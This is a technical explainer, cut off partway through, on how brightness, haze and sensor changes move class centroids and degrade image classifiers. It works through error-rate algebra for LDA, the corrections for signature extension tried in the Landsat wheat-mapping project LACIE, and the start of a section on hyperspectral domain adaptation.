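# Distribution shift between image datasets: how displaced class centroids degrade classifiers trained on one source and tested on another

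## How a change in brightness or contrast moves class centroids

An image classifier is a rule that assigns a label, such as "wheat" or "melanoma", to a pixel or a whole picture. The rule is fitted to labelled examples, and its accuracy on new images depends on how closely they resemble those examples. Distribution shift is any difference between those examples and the new images, and it is common between image datasets. For example, two hospitals may photograph the same types of cell through different microscopes, or a satellite may pass over the same farmland on a clear day and on a hazy one. Both datasets show the same classes, and a person could easily label either, yet a classifier fitted on one may do badly on the other. The dataset that supplies the training examples is the source, and the one that supplies the test images is the target.

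A classifier works on vectors of numbers, such as the four values of a pixel from a four-band satellite image or the hundreds or thousands of values a neural network computes from a photograph. These vectors lie in feature space, where the members of a class form a cloud. The class centroid μ is the mean of the cloud. The class covariance Σ is a matrix that describes how the members spread around the centroid. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. With a single feature, Σ is the variance σ².

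A radiometric change is a difference in recorded intensity caused by the light, atmosphere, sensor or processing rather than the content of the scene. It moves each class's cluster of data points in feature space, but does not move the trained classifier's boundary between the classes.

### Two classifiers built on centroids

The nearest-centroid classifier is the simplest rule that shows the problem. It assigns a new vector x to the class with the closest centroid. With two classes, 0 and 1, the boundary is the set of points equally far from the centroids μ₀ and μ₁. It passes through the midpoint m = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 at right angles to the class direction d = μ₁ − μ₀.

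Nearest-centroid classification ignores the spread of the classes. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes it into account, on the assumption that each class is Gaussian with its own centroid and that all classes share one covariance. It assigns x to class 1 when

wᵀ(x − m) > 0, with w = Σ⁻¹d.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives noisy features less weight and accounts for correlations between features. If all features are equally noisy and uncorrelated, w points along d and the two classifiers make the same predictions. Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, restate the classical result that no classifier has a lower error rate than the one using Σ⁻¹ when the two Gaussian classes are equally frequent and the parameters are known. That classifier's error rate is then Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution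 function and Δ = √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) is the distance between the centroids in units of the spread within a class.

The same geometry applies to a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a network whose weights stay fixed. The probe also uses a flat boundary to separate groups of vectors.

### How one scene yields different numbers

The physics is easiest to see in satellite images, because the operators publish the conversion factors. For Landsat, the American series of Earth-observing satellites that began in 1972, the United States Geological Survey (USGS) gives the radiance at the sensor as L = MQ + A, where Q is the pixel value and M and A are constants for each band. A similar formula, divided by the sine of the sun's elevation, gives reflectance, the share of incoming light that comes back. Ignoring the atmosphere, a field under a sun 30° above the horizon receives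 0.58 times the light it receives at 60°, so its pixel values are lower.

Sensors vary as well. Chander, Markham and Helder (2009), in *Summary of Current Radiometric Calibration Coefficients for Landsat MSS, TM, ETM+*, report that a recalibration of Landsat 5 changed the gain values for its first eight years by as much as 15%. Landsat 7 records in one of two gain settings. The low setting covers about 1.5 times the range of the high one, so the same patch of ground can have pixel values about a third lower in the low setting. Conversion to reflectance corrects for sun angle and the distance between Earth and sun, but not for the atmosphere.

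The atmosphere scatters sunlight into the sensor that never touched the ground. According to Washington and Lee University's *Haze Correction*, this light can make up as much as 70% of the signal in the blue band, while in the infrared bands it is insignificant. For ground-level photographs the usual description is Koschmieder's law, which *Haze Removal via Regional Saturation-Value Translation and Soft Segmentation* (2024) gives in the form

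I = Jt + a(1 − t).

Here J is the light from the scene, a is the atmospheric light, and t, the transmission, is the fraction of J that gets through. Haze therefore multiplies the signal by a number below one, which lowers contrast, and adds a constant.

### The effect of an affine change on a class

All these mechanisms multiply and add. In vector form they are affine changes,

x' = Ax + b,

where b is a vector of additions and A is a matrix. For band values A is usually diagonal, with one gain for each band. The consequences for a class follow in two lines. The mean of Ax + b over the class is

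μ' = Aμ + b.

Subtracting this from x' leaves A(x − μ), in which b no longer appears, so the covariance is

Σ' = AΣAᵀ.

The centroid moves by μ' − μ = (A − I)μ + b, where I is the identity matrix. If the change is purely additive, A equals I and every class moves by the same vector b, a common offset. If there is a gain, the displacement depends on μ and so differs from class to class.

If a dark class has its centroid at 40 in one band and a bright class at 60, both with a standard deviation of 5, a gain of 1.2 moves the centroids to 48 and 72 and raises the standard deviation to 6. The dark class moves by 8 and the bright class by 12. Haze with t = 0.7 and atmospheric light at 200 moves the original centroids to 88 and 102 and lowers the standard deviation to 3.5. Here the dark class moves more than the bright class, by 48 compared with 42, because haze shifts all values towards the atmospheric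 light and the dark class starts further from it.

In both cases the classes remain as separable as before. After haze the gap is 14 and the standard deviation 3.5, a ratio of 4, which is also the ratio of 20 to 5 in the clear image. This holds for any affine change with an invertible A, since

d'ᵀΣ'⁻¹d' = dᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ad = dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

An LDA classifier refitted to the changed images would be exactly as accurate on them as the old one was on the old images. Any accuracy the old classifier loses is therefore due to its boundary now being in the wrong place, which is why corrections are worth attempting.

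The algebra is exact for band values as long as the same A and b apply to every pixel and no value falls outside the recording scale. Real haze breaks the first condition. *O-HAZE* (2018), a benchmark of 45 outdoor scenes photographed with and without artificial haze, notes that the degradation varies from pixel to pixel with distance from the camera, and that transmission falls exponentially with that distance. A class that occurs both near and far therefore undergoes a mixture of affine changes, which widens or stretches its cloud. Undoing the haze also has practical limits. Where the transmission t is as low as 0.1, it requires dividing by 0.1, which turns a difference of 10 between the observed and the atmospheric light into 100 in the restored image and amplifies the noise tenfold.

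The affine description is only an approximation for the outputs of a deep network. To first order, a small change ε in the pixels changes the output f(x) by J(x)ε, where J(x) is now the matrix of the network's derivatives at the image x. Because this matrix differs between images, adding the same amount of light to every picture can shift their features by different vectors, so a common offset in pixel values can become offsets that vary by class. The quality of the approximation has to be measured by experiment. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) fitted maps from the features of ordinary pictures to the features of the same pictures upside down, in the early image network AlexNet. Classification from the mapped features got somewhat worse in the deeper layers. Because the experiment used flips, it gives only indirect evidence about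 changes in brightness or contrast.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied nine kinds of edit to photographs and measured how far the output vectors of six large networks moved. Every edit moved the vectors, and accuracy fell roughly linearly with the distance moved, but the losses from radiometric edits were small. A linear probe on DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, classified 86.6% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell to 85.7% with altered brightness, 86.4% with altered contrast and 86.1% with synthetic fog. On a set of food photographs, where accuracy was 94.1% without edits, the same three edits lowered it by between 2.3 and 3.3 percentage points. Networks of this size evidently remove most of the effect of a simple change in brightness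 before it reaches the classifier, whereas a classifier that uses raw band values receives the full change.

### Error rates under a common offset

To see how a displaced centroid affects the classifier, suppose that two equally frequent Gaussian classes share the covariance Σ, the LDA rule is fitted to the source, and every target vector is shifted by δ. The rule computes the score wᵀ(x − m). In the source, this score has mean wᵀ(μ₀ − m) = −wᵀd/2 = −Δ²/2 for class 0 and +Δ²/2 for class 1. The shift adds wᵀδ to both means. It does not change the variance of the score, wᵀΣw = dᵀΣ⁻¹d = Δ², so the standard deviation remains Δ.

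A member of class 0 goes to the wrong side when its score exceeds zero, and a member of class 1 when its score falls below zero. Dividing the means by the standard deviation gives the two error rates:

class 0: Φ(−Δ/2 + wᵀδ/Δ)

class 1: Φ(−Δ/2 − wᵀδ/Δ).

Fang and colleagues' general expression for the error of any linear rule gives the same result when both means move by δ. The error rate rises for one class and falls slightly for the other. In the one-band example, d = 20 and σ² = 25, so w = 0.8 and Δ = 4. The threshold lies at 50, two standard deviations from each centroid, and accuracy is 97.7%. Adding 8 to every target pixel gives wᵀδ/Δ = 6.4/4 = 1.6, which is the offset in units of the standard deviation. The error rate becomes Φ(−0.4), or 34.5%, for the dark class and almost zero for the bright class, so accuracy falls to about 83%.

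| Amount added to every target pixel | Dark pixels misclassified | Bright pixels misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 0.3% | 94.1% |
| 8 | 34.5% | 0.02% | 82.8% |
| 12 | 65.5% | under 0.01% | 67.2% |

Small offsets barely reduce overall accuracy, because one class gains nearly as much as the other loses. For small δ, the overall error grows with the square of the offset. Once the offset exceeds about one standard deviation, the gain no longer makes up for the loss. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show that the errors fall mostly on one class. At an offset of 8, a map would still classify five out of six pixels correctly but miss a third of the dark class.

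The gain of 1.2 lowers accuracy about as much as adding 8 does. It moves the centroids to 48 and 72, and with the threshold still at 50, 36.9% of dark pixels are classified as bright and accuracy is 81.5%. Under the haze described above, nearly every pixel lies above 50, so accuracy drops to one half.

With several features, only the part of the offset along w matters. An offset at right angles to w moves both clouds parallel to the boundary and changes no label. An offset can still cause errors in a band where the classes have the same mean. Suppose the example has a second band in which both classes average 50, with the same standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the first band. The second band can't separate the classes by itself, but it can be used to remove some of the noise in the first, so LDA subtracts 0.8 times the second band from the first. Δ rises to 6.7 and the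 error on the source falls to 0.04%. If the target is brighter by 8 in the second band only, LDA misclassifies 11.5% of the bright class, while a nearest-centroid classifier, which ignores that band, is unaffected. If the target is brighter by 8 in both bands, most of the change cancels in the subtraction. LDA then misclassifies 0.3% of the dark class and the nearest-centroid rule 34.5%. The same haze can therefore cause many errors in one classifier and few in another fitted on the same pixels. With more than two classes, each pair has its own w, so an offset that confuses wheat with barley may not confuse water with forest.

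### Five kinds of change between datasets

A common offset is the easiest change to repair, since subtracting one vector undoes it. It also leaves the ranking of the images intact. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member of class 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of class 0. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, state that for Gaussian scores it equals Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the mean scores divided by their standard deviation. Their experiments concern language models, but the formula holds for Gaussian scores of any origin. The formula contains no threshold, and in the one-band example adding 8 leaves AUROC at 99.8% even though accuracy drops by 15 points. If a classifier still ranks target images well but labels them badly, its boundary is probably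 misplaced.

Class-specific offsets shift each class by a different amount. Suppose the dark class moves up by 8 and the bright class stays at 60. The source threshold now gives an accuracy of 81.6%, much as before, but the gap between the classes has shrunk from 20 to 12, and even the best threshold, at 54, gets only 88.5% right. Subtracting the same amount from every image cannot recover the rest of the lost accuracy. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, give each class its own shift vector and study a classifier whose weights are the class means in the new data. Their bound on its loss depends only on the differences between the class shifts, so a shift common to all classes drops out, though it would still affect a classifier that keeps its source threshold.

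The covariance can change without moving the centroids, for example when a noisier sensor doubles the standard deviation from 5 to 10. The classifier then mislabels Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of each class, so accuracy is 84.1%. An offset of 8 gives a similar accuracy, but here the errors are split equally between the two classes and no other threshold would do better. With several features, the correlations may change too, and then the source's w weights the features wrongly even if no centroid has moved.

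A changed class direction means that the vector from one centroid to the other points elsewhere in the target, so the classes differ in somewhat different ways in the two datasets. In *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*, Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026) work out the LDA case in which the classes lie symmetrically about the same centre in both datasets and every feature has unit variance. If the direction turns by an angle θ, the source classifier's error rate on the target is Φ(−(Δ/2) cos θ). For Δ = 4, the error is 7.9% at 45° and 15.9% at 60°. At 90° the classifier does no better than chance, and at larger angles it does worse. Recentring, which subtracts each dataset's own mean from its features, does not help because the centre has not moved. Unlike a common offset, the rotation also lowers AUROC, to 92.1% at 60°. The brain scans discussed later allow a test of whether real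 datasets differ in this way.

The last kind of shift changes only the proportions in which the classes occur and leaves each class where it was. *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (2022) analyses LDA in this setting. If 90% of the target pixels are dark, the threshold at 50 still misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so accuracy stays at 97.7%. Moving the threshold to 52.7 would raise it to 98.8%, so the loss is slight in this example. The greater danger is a wrong diagnosis. The overall mean of the target has fallen from 50 to 42, as it would if the image were darker, so recentring would correct for a change in brightness that never happened. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medical images. A new scanner and a new frequency of disease can alter a model's outputs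 in similar ways, and a correction designed for one can severely harm the model when the other is the cause.

Real datasets usually combine several of these changes. A gain changes the covariance as well as the centroids, and if it differs between bands, it also rotates the direction from one class centroid to another.

### A simple measure of displacement

A rough measure of how far a target dataset has moved from its source needs no labels. It is the absolute difference between the target and source means of each feature, divided by that feature's standard deviation in the source and averaged over all features. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) applies this measure to skin photographs. Its classifier was trained to tell melanoma from other lesions on HAM10000, an archive of 10,015 images that mostly show light skin. On 342 held-out images from the same archive, the displacement was 0.131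 and accuracy was 84.8%. On 100 images of dark skin from other collections, the displacement was 1.751 and accuracy was 64.0%.

Both test sets are half melanoma, against 11% of the training images, so a difference in class mix cannot account for the gap between 0.131 and 1.751. But skin tone, clinic and camera all changed together, and two datasets are too few to establish a trend. Attia and Mukherjee linked displacement to error more closely with a second measurement in the same experiment. They checked how well the main directions of variation in the training data could reproduce each image's features. The classifier was right on 51 of the 63 external images that passed this check (81.0%), which leaves 13 correct answers among the other 37.

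The measure does not depend on w, so a large value may come from an offset that changes no label. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar effect in mammograms. With 250 examinations in the test set, comparing the classifier's outputs detected a change in image acquisition in only 25% of trials, whereas comparing features from any trained network detected it in at least 80%. Much of that change evidently lay in directions that the classifier barely used. Opposite movements of the classes can also cancel. If the dark class rises by 5 and the bright class falls by 5, the mean of an evenly mixed dataset stays the same and the displacement is zero, even though the gap between the classes has halved.

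A change in class mix is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it can produce the same overall displacement as a change in brightness. In the one-band example, the standard deviation of the whole source, both classes together, is 11.2. Adding 8 to every pixel gives a displacement of 0.72 standard deviations, and so does keeping the pixel values unchanged but drawing 90% of the pixels from the dark class. With labels for even a few target images, one can distinguish the two cases by computing the displacement separately for each class, in units of that class's standard deviation. The displacement is 1.6 for both classes after the addition and zero for both after the change in mix.

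## Landsat wheat maps: correcting class signatures for haze and sun angle

Labels from the target settle such questions, but they cost money, and one of the first large projects to map crops from space aimed to use few of them. In 1974 NASA and two other American agencies began the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE) to estimate wheat production in the world's main growing regions. LACIE estimated yield from weather records and the area under wheat from Landsat images. The satellite's scanner recorded four bands, one green, one red and two in the near infrared. Analysts worked on sample segments, which were rectangles of about 9 by 11 kilometres (117 lines of 196 pixels).

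A classifier for one segment needs fields whose crop is known, and someone has to visit them or identify them on aerial photographs. LACIE's planners hoped to do this in only a few segments. For each class in such a segment, they computed the centroid and covariance, together called the class's signature. Signature extension meant using the signatures from one segment, the source, to classify other segments, the targets, in the same growing region. Thadani (1977) reports that the original plan relied heavily on signature extension and that the effort was "generally unsuccessful" because the signatures of wheat and of everything else differed too much between segments. Badhwar (1980), in *Crop Emergence Date Determination from Spectral Data*, reached much the same conclusion and added that signatures from one part of a segment did not always fit the rest of it.

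### Causes in the air and on the ground

Thadani divides the causes into two groups. Haze and the height of the sun affect the light, and an affine transformation with a diagonal matrix describes their effects well. It has eight parameters, a gain and an offset for each of the four bands, which are the same for every class. Soil colour and soil moisture change the ground itself, and Thadani knew of no suitable model for their effects. LACIE's researchers therefore tried partitioning, in which they grouped segments with similar ground and estimated affine corrections only within a group.

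An expression that Badhwar uses for the reflectance of a field makes it clear why soil resists an affine correction:

ρ = fρᵥ + (1 − f)ρₛ.

Here f is the share of the ground that plants cover, ρᵥ is the reflectance of the plants and ρₛ is that of the soil. If rain or a different soil type changes ρₛ, the reflectance of the field changes by (1 − f) times as much. This is 80% of the soil's change for a young crop that covers a fifth of the ground, and 10% for a dense crop that covers nine tenths. Two fields with identical pixel values but different plant cover will therefore change by different amounts, and no single gain and added constant can reproduce both changes.

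Differences in planting date also shift class signatures. In the near infrared, wheat brightens after it emerges, peaks in mid-season and darkens again. Badhwar fitted this course with a curve of the form c·t^α·exp(−βt²), where t is the date and c, α and β are constants. A later start shifts the curve without changing its shape. At Garden City in Kansas, the 1975 crop ran about 14 days behind that of 1976, and even within one segment in North Dakota, Badhwar's estimates of emergence ranged from day 127 to day 138 of the year. A single image can thus show some wheat still brightening and some near its peak. Where farmers sow later, the wheat centroid shifts but the bare-soil centroid does not, so the offset is class-specific. Badhwar proposed estimating each pixel's emergence date and shifting its curve to match, but that requires a series of images.

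The effects of air and ground are also not fully separate. Plants and soils reflect light unevenly in different directions, so a lower sun does not dim them all by the same factor. *Signature extension for sun angle, volume 1* reports correction coefficients that varied by 15–20% with the crop's growth stage and by 10–20% with its type. Lambeck (1977), in *Signature Extension Preprocessing for Landsat MSS Data*, accepts that each material can have its own gain and additive term, but applies average values to all of them. Every correction in this section makes the same compromise, except one that lets each class's signature shift independently.

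### Matching clusters

The usual procedure adjusted the class signatures and left the target pixels unchanged. It applied an affine transformation to each source centroid and covariance, then used the transformed signatures to classify the target. This required estimating the transformation's matrix A and vector b without target labels.

One way is to cluster each image's pixels by value, which requires no labels, and match the source clusters to the target clusters. Henderson (1975) introduced an algorithm of this type, MASC (Multiplicative and Additive Signature Correction), and reported very good results on all three pairs of agricultural datasets tested.

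ROOSTER, a later algorithm, matches clusters by rank. In every band it orders each image's cluster means from darkest to brightest, so each cluster has four ranks, one per band. It then pairs source and target clusters with similar ranks and fits a regression line through the paired means in each band. The slope is the gain and the intercept is the addition. Ranks are a sensible choice because a positive gain and an addition never change the order of the means.

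Suppose that a band has cluster means of 20, 40 and 60 in the source, and that haze in the target multiplies every value by 0.7 and adds 21. The target means are 35, 49 and 63, and the regression recovers 0.7 and 21 exactly. Now suppose that the target has no fields of the middle kind but has some of a brighter kind, absent from the source, with a mean of 84. The target means are then 35, 63 and 84. ROOSTER still pairs the clusters in order of brightness, and the regression gives a gain of about 1.2 and an addition of about 12. The correction therefore raises the contrast of the signatures, although the haze lowered the contrast of the image.

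Lambeck, of the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, where MASC also originated, called cluster matching unreliable because source and target often differed in composition, and nobody could predict when. The institute turned to correcting for identifiable physical effects and to drawing signatures from several segments or dates, an early form of mixed-source training.

### Maximum likelihood

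MLEST (Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Signature Transformation), which Thadani describes, needs no matched clusters. It treats the target as a mixture of the source's K classes after an unknown affine change. The probability density of a target pixel x is then

p(x) = π₁N(x; Aμ₁ + b, AΣ₁Aᵀ) + … + πₖN(x; Aμₖ + b, AΣₖAᵀ), with k = K in the last term,

where N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density and each π is the share of one class. Starting from a first guess, the algorithm adds up log p(x) over the target pixels and adjusts A and b in whatever direction increases the total, until it stops rising.

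The algorithm fits the source's class centroids to the target data by shifting and scaling them all together. Thadani notes that the method can estimate the shares of wheat and non-wheat at the same time, which in principle guards against mistaking a change in class mix for a change in brightness. Thadani also suggests a version in which A is a full matrix, which might capture some of the ground effects as well.

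### Physical models of haze

ATCOR (Atmospheric Correction) estimates the haze in each image separately and never compares their crops. It takes the sun's angle as given and reads the haze level from certain dark objects in the scene, whose brightness is mostly scattered light. An atmospheric model then supplies, for each band, the two coefficients p and q that link the reflectance ρ on the ground to the recorded value, x = pρ + q. With one such equation for the source and one for the target, ρ drops out, and the correction for the signatures has

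gain p_target/p_source and addition q_target − (p_target/p_source)·q_source.

Lambeck's own algorithm, XSTAR, reduces the haze correction to a single unknown. It assumes that haze draws all pixel values in a band towards a fixed value x*, which they would reach if the haze hid the ground completely. Correcting to a standard level of haze then takes the form

x' = gx + (1 − g)x*, with g = exp(αγ),

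where γ measures the excess haze in the scene and α is a known constant for each band, from 1.27 in the green to 0.77 in the longer infrared band. Lambeck chose x* by fitting ten pairs of images from consecutive days.

To find γ, XSTAR uses the fact that farmland pixels lie close to a plane in the four-dimensional feature space, with one axis for the brightness of the soil and another for the greenness of the plants. Haze shifts this plane in a third direction, which Lambeck calls yellow, and XSTAR sets γ so that the scene's average yellow value matches a standard one. Crops and soils hardly vary in that direction, so a segment with more wheat and less pasture should have almost the same yellow value. This makes the haze estimate less sensitive to class mix than one based on mean brightness would be.

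Lambeck tested XSTAR on 58 pairs of winter-wheat images from consecutive days, measuring the distance between the two days' mean vectors in Landsat pixel-value units. An experiment with artificially shifted signatures had suggested that wheat estimates could tolerate a distance of about 3. Correcting for sun angle alone brought 16 pairs within that limit, and XSTAR brought 31. On 32 pairs from spring-wheat country, the number rose from 10 to 20. XSTAR did worst where the haze was patchy or where cloud, shadow or snow covered more than a fifth of the scene. Over a third of the pairs remained outside the limit after XSTAR, even though the ground was the same on both days.

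### Seven algorithms on simulated data

Abotteen, Levy and colleagues made the fullest comparison in *Performance Tests of Signature Extension Algorithms*. They tested seven algorithms: MLEST, ATCOR, ROOSTER, a modified ROOSTER, UHMLE (a maximum likelihood method from the University of Houston), OSCAR (another cluster matcher) and a modified OSCAR. OSCAR tries transformations that map two source clusters onto two target clusters, checks how closely each one aligns the other clusters, and averages the best five.

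The measure was the percentage difference from local accuracy, which is the accuracy of signatures from labelled fields in the target itself:

100 × (accuracy with source signatures − local accuracy) / local accuracy.

If local accuracy is 80%, a score of −10% means that the source signatures classify 72% of the pixels correctly.

Abotteen and colleagues ran a controlled test on artificial images with four classes: wheat, barley, stubble and grass. They took the class centroids and covariances from fields in Hill County, Montana, and used a program to draw Gaussian pixels with those statistics. The target image came from the same distributions after an affine change that imitated a different sun angle. They made four pairs of source and target images, one for each of four satellite passes, and ran three of the algorithms on them.

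Without correction, the source signatures scored −44.1% on average. Local accuracy averaged 95.5%, so they classified only about 54% of the pixels correctly. The first of the four pairs scored −99.3%, far worse than choosing at random between wheat and non-wheat, because LACIE's classifier rejected any pixel too far from every signature. It set the limit so that only 1% of a class's true members would lie beyond it. In this pair the classifier found no wheat and recognised under 1% of the non-wheat pixels, so it must have rejected nearly all of them. Such a rule makes a displaced centroid easier to notice, since a classifier without the rule would have labelled every pixel.

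MLEST recovered almost all of the loss and scored −1.7%. ROOSTER scored −9.4% with clusters and 0.0% with class means from labelled fields in both areas. Using labelled fields this way isn't practical, because anyone who has them in the target area can train there directly. But the regression lost no accuracy when the pairs of means were right, so the whole 9.4% loss came from the clusters. Most of it arose in the first pair of areas, where ROOSTER with clusters scored −29.6%.

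### Consecutive days in Kansas

Real images came from seven pairs of Landsat passes over test sites in Finney, Saline and Ellis counties in Kansas. The two passes in each pair were one day apart, so crops, soils and sun angle were almost the same and the main difference was the atmosphere.

| Correction | Simulated data | Consecutive days |
|---|---|---|
| ROOSTER, class means from labelled fields in both areas | 0.0% | −1.6% |
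| MLEST | −1.7% | −1.8% |
| OSCAR | – | −2.4% |
| ROOSTER, clusters in both areas | −9.4% | −3.7% |
| ATCOR | – | −4.3% |
| UHMLE, pixels from selected target fields | −7.1% | −5.1% |
| None | −44.1% | −6.6% |
| ROOSTER, labelled fields in the source and clusters in the target | – | −7.1% |
| UHMLE, all pixels of the surveyed area | – | −10.6% |

There was much less to correct here than in the simulation, and the ranking of the methods is only suggestive. Abotteen and colleagues left UHMLE out of their statistical analysis because its scores varied so widely. Among the other ten procedures, which included the uncorrected signatures, the differences were significant only at the 6 or 7% level, and the researchers concluded that no algorithm was significantly better than another. The comparison used only seven pairs, and local accuracy ranged from 66% to 96%.

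The loss was also uneven across the two classes, which the average doesn't show. In one Finney County pair, the uncorrected signatures scored only −3.8% overall, but −17.8% on wheat and +0.6% on non-wheat. A common offset would produce this pattern. In the Ellis County pair, the loss was mostly on non-wheat, at −28.5%, compared with −1.0% on wheat.

Abotteen and colleagues could check how much of the remaining loss a better estimate of A and b would have removed, because both images in a pair showed the same ground. They plotted the second day's pixel values against the first day's, band by band, and fitted a straight line. In principle this gives the best affine correction available, but it scored −2.8%, no better than MLEST. So the remaining loss probably came less from poor estimates than from changes that one gain and one addition per band cannot describe.

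The estimated coefficients support the same conclusion. If haze is uniform, Koschmieder's law implies a gain equal to the target's transmission divided by the source's, and an addition equal to the atmospheric light times one minus that gain. In every band, a hazier source should therefore need a gain above one and a negative addition, and a clearer source should need a gain below one and a positive addition. Many of the estimates instead had gains above one in some bands and below one in others. Abotteen and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven haze and partly to the change in viewing angle from one day to the next.

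Total wheat area mattered more to LACIE than a correct label for each pixel, and the corrections helped even less with area than with labels. Uncorrected signatures gave a wheat share that differed from the local estimate by 4.1 percentage points on average, against 4.2 for MLEST and 4.3 for ATCOR. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total, so a more accurate map does not always give a more accurate total. The local estimates were far from the surveyed shares, so even perfect signature extension would have left a large error.

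### When every class may move on its own

UHMLE was the only method that did not assume a shared affine change. It started from the source signatures and estimated a new centroid, covariance and share for every subclass from the unlabelled target pixels. In theory it could follow the class-specific offsets that soil and planting dates cause, but its results were unstable. With all pixels of the surveyed area as input, its scores on the Kansas pairs ranged from −29.5% to +7.3% and averaged −10.6%, which was worse than no correction. In the Ellis County pair it lost 49% of the local accuracy on wheat and gained 61% on non-wheat.

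One reason may be the number of unknowns. The simulated classes had two subclasses each, making eight subclasses in all. In four bands, each subclass has 4 unknowns for its centroid and 10 for its covariance. Adding the seven independent subclass shares brings the total to 119, compared with eight for an affine correction with a diagonal matrix.

The greater weakness is that nothing in unlabelled data ties a cluster to the name "wheat". In MLEST the classes keep their relative positions, which identify them. Once each class can move separately, the Gaussian that began as wheat may settle on pasture and fit the pixels just as well. The result then depends heavily on the starting point. *Maximum likelihood signature estimation*, which sets out methods of this kind, presents them as a way to use good first estimates from nearby segments. In the first simulated pair the starting point was very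 poor, and UHMLE found no wheat, although the pixels were Gaussian exactly as it assumed. Abotteen and colleagues mention a later version that first shifts all the signatures by a common vector, then lets each class move separately.

UHMLE's average also improved, from −10.6% to −5.1%, when it used only pixels from selected target fields. The surveyed area as a whole contained ground that the training classes represented poorly, and a method that must assign every pixel to a class will distort a signature to fit that ground.

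### Which scene was hazier

Abotteen and colleagues also sorted the pairs by eye into clear and hazy scenes. Averaged over the ten procedures, the score was −1.71% when the source was hazier, −4.26% when both scenes were clear and −4.82% when the target was hazier. This difference was significant at the 5% level. Uncorrected signatures did worst when the target was hazier, averaging −12.8% on the two such pairs, against about −4% in the other conditions. MLEST averaged about −3% on the same two pairs, so the correction helped most when the target was hazier.

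If haze is perfectly uniform, a correct affine correction can be reversed, so it should work equally well in both directions. Patchy haze could explain the asymmetry. It widens the classes in the hazy image, and signatures from a clear source do not include that extra spread, so the classifier rejects or mislabels pixels that local signatures would accept. Signatures from a hazy source are too broad for a clear target, which is often a less serious problem. But haze can hardly be the only cause, because pairs with two clear scenes did almost as badly as those with a hazier target. There are also only two pairs for each of the hazy conditions.

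In all seven pairs, the source and target also covered the same ground, so the algorithms did not face LACIE's hardest problem. *An evaluation of the signature extension approach to large area crop inventories* tested another cluster matcher, CROP-A, across ten different segments in Kansas. There was too little haze to show whether CROP-A corrected for it. In some cases, however, the algorithm made serious errors and lowered classification accuracy, most likely because it adjusted for differences between the fields themselves.

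## Hyperspectral land-cover maps: aligning each class centroid and covariance

The first Landsat scanner recorded four broad bands. A hyperspectral sensor records hundreds of narrow ones, which can separate materials that look alike in the broad bands. Labelling pixels is still expensive, so researchers want to train a classifier on one scene and use it to map another, a task they now call domain adaptation.

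Tuia, Persello and Bruzzone (2016) point out in *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data* that narrow bands also respond to small changes in light, atmosphere and viewing angle. In one test they describe, NASA's Hyperion sensor imaged two separate areas of the Okavango Delta in Botswana from orbit. A classifier using a small set of bands chosen to separate the land-cover classes labelled 92.7% of test pixels correctly in the area that supplied its training pixels, but only 64.4% in the other. When the selection also favoured bands that changed little between the areas, accuracy was 91.0% in the first area and 80.7% in the second, recovering 16 of the 28 percentage points lost.

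Even one survey can contain such differences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-domain Hyperspectral Image Classification based on Bi-directional Domain Adaptation*, note that an aircraft may need days or weeks to cover a large region, so it images some strips under a clear sky and others under partial cloud. Plants also keep growing during that time. Alignment methods transform the source data to resemble the target instead of discarding bands.

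### Matching the overall means

The simplest alignment adds the difference between the two overall means to every source pixel and refits the classifier. It needs no target labels, and it can help even when the change is not purely additive. In the earlier haze example, the overall mean rises from 50 to 95. The refitted threshold of 95 lies halfway between the hazy classes and restores accuracy to 97.7%.

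This works because both datasets contain equal shares of the two classes. In the earlier example, where the dark class made up 90% of the target and nothing else changed, matching the means moves the threshold to 42. The classifier then mislabels 34.5% of the dark class, and accuracy falls to 69%.

Real scenes can differ this much. Two airborne images of Pavia, Italy, one of the city centre and one of the university, are a standard test pair. Meadow makes up 8% of the labelled pixels in the centre and 47% at the university, according to the counts in Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Topology-Aware Neighborhood Learning for Source-Free Cross-Scene Hyperspectral Image Classification*.

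### Correlation alignment

*Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) proposed matching the covariance as well. Its method, correlation alignment (CORAL), starts from features normalised to mean zero and variance one within each dataset. If the class mix is the same in both datasets, this normalisation already removes any gain and offset in a single band. But it doesn't change the correlations between bands, which can also differ between datasets.

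Let C_S and C_T be the covariances of all source pixels and all target pixels, whatever their class. CORAL seeks a matrix A that brings A·C_S·Aᵀ as close as possible to C_T. If both covariances are invertible, the match is exact with

x' = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2) x,

where C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. Multiplying by C_S^(−1/2) whitens the source, which means that it removes all correlations and leaves a variance of one in every direction. Multiplying by C_T^(1/2) then recolours it with the covariance of the target. The user fits a classifier on the transformed source pixels, with their original labels, and applies it directly to the target.

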